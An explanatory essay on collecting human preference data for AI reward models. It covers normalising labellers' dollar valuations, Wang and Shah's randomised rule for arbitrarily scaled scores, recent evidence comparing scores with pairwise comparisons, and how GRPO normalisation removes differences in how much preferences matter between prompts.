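Dividing by each labeller's standard deviation assumes that everyone's preferences are equally spread out. Benjamin and colleagues raised the same objection to standardising survey answers. Suppose Ana labels medical prompts and values three improvements at $2, $10 and $18, while Ben labels prompts about style and values three at $0.20, $1 and $1.80. After the division, both sets become 0.31, 1.53 and 2.76, so Ben's $1 improvement counts as much as Ana's $10 one, which is the confusion between style and safety that the dollar amounts were meant to prevent.

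Assigning prompts at random would give Ana and Ben a similar mix, but the division would still erase a real difference if Ana cared more about good answers in general. Whitfill and Slocum justify the division by showing that multiplying all of a person's rewards by a constant doesn't change which model that person prefers. That is correct for one person, but when several people's judgements train the same model, the constants determine how much influence each person has.

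Without the division, wealth would affect that influence. A rich labeller might name $10 for an improvement that a student values just as highly but would pay only $2 for. Whitfill and Slocum assume that an extra dollar always adds the same amount to a person's utility, which is reasonable for small sums and a single person but doesn't imply that a dollar is worth the same to everyone. Dividing by the standard deviation removes differences in wealth, but it also removes differences in how much people care, and the amounts alone can't separate the two.

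The labellers never paid anything, but Whitfill and Slocum cite research which found that hypothetical and real payments are often similar. If a labeller doubles every amount because the money is imaginary, the division cancels the exaggeration, but it doesn't help if the labeller exaggerates only on topics that sound serious. Labellers were also judging answers to other people's questions, so they might understate the value of safe medical advice that they didn't need themselves.

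Labellers made some of the judgements in a different format, giving one reference improvement a value of 1 and rating other improvements relative to it. This is close to a calibration question, and it would correct for the stretch without assuming equal spread if everyone valued the reference improvement equally. Whitfill and Slocum combined the two formats to get a larger dataset.

Both the theorem and the proposed solution concern a single set of preferences, which Whitfill and Slocum take to be the developer's. They prove that with enough accurate amounts, their method always finds the model this developer prefers. The five labellers, however, agreed on only about 67% of the pairs in a separate check. If they all shared the developer's preferences and differed only through independent mistakes, each would have had to choose the wrong answer about 21% of the time. It is more likely that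 some of them had different preferences. To serve people with conflicting preferences, a developer needs preference strengths that are comparable between people and a view about how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

### Do arbitrary scores tell us anything beyond order?

Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove that people's scores can be informative beyond their order even when the units are arbitrary. Many researchers have concluded that only the order of such scores and amounts is informative. In the paper's simplest case, two reviewers are each randomly assigned one of two papers. Each reviewer's score is an unknown increasing function of the paper's true quality. Neither reviewer compares the papers, so a method that uses only each reviewer's order has to guess which paper is better, and is right half the time.

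Choosing the paper with the higher score isn't guaranteed to do better than choosing at random. Suppose that true quality lies between 0 and 1, the first reviewer reports it exactly, and the second adds 1. The second reviewer's paper always gets the higher score but is better only half the time. A fixed rule that sometimes chooses the lower-scored paper can't guarantee an improvement either, because the two reviewers may use the scale identically, in which case the higher-scored paper is better.

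Wang and Shah's solution is to choose at random, but to favour the higher score more when the gap is larger. One version chooses the paper with the higher score with probability

(1 + w)/2, where w = gap / (1 + gap).

To see why this works, call the true qualities of the better and worse papers x and y, and the two reporting functions f and g. Depending on who reviews which paper, the better paper's lead is either f(x) − g(y) or g(x) − f(y). These two leads add up to

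[f(x) − f(y)] + [g(x) − g(y)],

which is positive because both functions are increasing. So if the better paper trails under one assignment, it must lead by a wider margin under the other. The rule puts more trust in wider margins, and therefore gains more in the second case than it loses in the first.

The table applies the rule to papers with true qualities of 0.8 and 0.3. The first reviewer reports the true quality, and the second adds a constant to it.

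| Second reviewer adds | Better paper's lead if first reviewer has it | Better paper's lead if second reviewer has it | Chance of choosing correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 66.7% |
| 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 56.7% |
| 100 | −99.5 | 100.5 | 50.002% |

The random rule's chance of being right is always above 50%, but it can be arbitrarily close to 50%. Wang and Shah leave open how to bound the gain for particular kinds of reviewers. In their simulation with one reviewer who adds 1, the rule was right about 54.5% of the time. When reviewers use the scale identically, choosing the higher score would always be right, but the random rule was right only a little over 60% of the time.

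Randomness is still needed with more reviewers. If each reviewer scores one of the two papers and one reviewer's bias is larger than all the other scores combined, that reviewer alone decides which paper has the higher average. Wang and Shah instead pair up the scores for the two papers at random, apply their rule to each pair and take a majority vote. They also extend the method to ranking many papers when each reviewer scores two of them. This version beat the best method based on order alone, but its advantage shrank as the number of papers grew.

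The result assumes, much as vignette equivalence does, that everyone would agree on the papers' true qualities if they used the same scale. It also only concerns which paper is better, not by how much, so it doesn't solve the problem of trade-offs between prompts. Stronger assumptions, such as a shift and stretch for each reviewer, can allow larger gains but can also make results worse. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, programme chair of a 2012 machine learning conference, who tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful".

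### Recent tests of scores against comparisons

Recent evidence doesn't clearly favour either format. In *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained two reward models for an image generator. One learned from people's scores for individual images on a five-point scale, and the other from choices between two images generated from the same prompt. The generator produced sharper textures and fewer visible faults when trained with the score-based model. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the extra information in scores, which they say measure quality on "a calibrated scale".

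The comparison consists of example images, and the two sets of judgements differed in more than format. Scorers rated quality and fidelity, while people who chose between images had to prioritise faithfulness to the prompt, then freedom from distortion, then texture and beauty. Two people using the same five-point scale may also mean different things by a 4.

In robotics, reward models agreed with people more when comparing two robot attempts than when scoring one at a time. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) tested reward models on 1,000 examples that people had also rated. The best model's judgements had a rank correlation with people's of 0.55 for comparisons and 0.42 for single scores, and all the other models tested showed the same pattern. But this measures how well reward models express their judgements in each format, so it doesn't show which format people should use when providing training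 data.

Human comparisons and scores are both unreliable when the differences are small. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on video generation, notes that people have to break ties arbitrarily when two videos are almost equally good, and that scores become noisy when a video falls near the boundary between two categories.

Scores can order items better than comparisons do, even though comparisons are meant for ordering. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), researchers selected pairs of texts that a language model's direct scores ranked in the opposite order from Bradley-Terry scores based on earlier human comparisons. Four people then judged the pairs without knowing which method had favoured which text. Excluding ties, they agreed with the language model in all but one case. The result covers only selected disagreements, and the model's scores had the advantage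 of all coming from one rater.

Training can also combine the two formats. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that reducing the error in predicted scores also lowers an upper limit on how often a reward model misorders two answers. The proof assumes that the training scores are correct, which is less plausible when they come from many people who use the scale differently.

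Graded comparisons, in which raters can say that one answer is "slightly better" or "much better", are a compromise between scores and plain choices. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* proves that such grades can make learning more efficient than plain choices if the grades are right on average across people. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, propose another framework for training on them. But grades bring back differences in scale use, because raters may have different thresholds for "much better". Raters who need a larger difference before saying it will seem to have weaker preferences than they do. A rater who shifts every judgement in favour of the first answer shown could even reverse a close preference.

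### When order is enough

If a developer generates ten answers to a prompt and shows the user the best one, only the ranking of the answers matters. Sun and colleagues point out that the best answer would stay the same under any increasing transformation of the true rewards. The transformation could differ from prompt to prompt, so comparisons within each prompt are sufficient.

Strength of preference matters even within one prompt if the outcome is uncertain. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of an AI system choosing between a safe action with a mediocre result and a risky one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. Suppose the safe result is worth 5, and the risky action has a 90% chance of a result worth 8 and a 10% chance of a bad one. If the bad result is worth 0, the risky action is better, with an average of 7.2. If it is worth −40, the average is 3.2 and the safe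 action is better, even though the order of the three results is the same.

A developer also needs to compare the strengths of people's preferences to choose one answer when they disagree, as raters A and B do, unless counting votes is enough. Training one model on many prompts requires strengths that are comparable between prompts too. Liu and colleagues' survey of learning from human feedback describes the usual goal as maximising the average reward over all prompts, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In that average, an improvement worth 100 counts 500 times as much as one worth 0.2.

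Ranking answers correctly is not enough for efficient training either. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a common type of reinforcement learning is slow when the reward model gives almost the same reward to all the answers a language model is likely to produce. This holds even if the reward model puts every answer in the right order.

Some training methods then remove part of the information about strength. Xu and colleagues use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several outputs for each prompt, subtracts their average reward from each output's reward and divides the result by their standard deviation. Rewards of 0 and 0.2 for two answers to a spelling prompt become −1 and 1, and so do rewards of 0 and 100 for two answers to a medical prompt.

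With three or more answers to a prompt, the spacing between their rewards still matters. Rewards of 0, 1 and 10 become −0.82, −0.59 and 1.41, while rewards of 0, 9 and 10 become −1.41, 0.59 and 0.82. Curved reporting functions can therefore affect training. Normalization removes a stretch that applies to all the answers to a prompt, but it also removes any real difference in importance between prompts.

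A developer who pays for willingness-to-pay judgements and then trains with GRPO in this form will lose much of the information those judgements add. Xu and colleagues restore some control by selecting prompts by how widely their rewards vary and by reweighting rewards for different image categories. A developer who wants the medical correction to count for more than the spelling correction would similarly have to weight the prompts or leave out the division.
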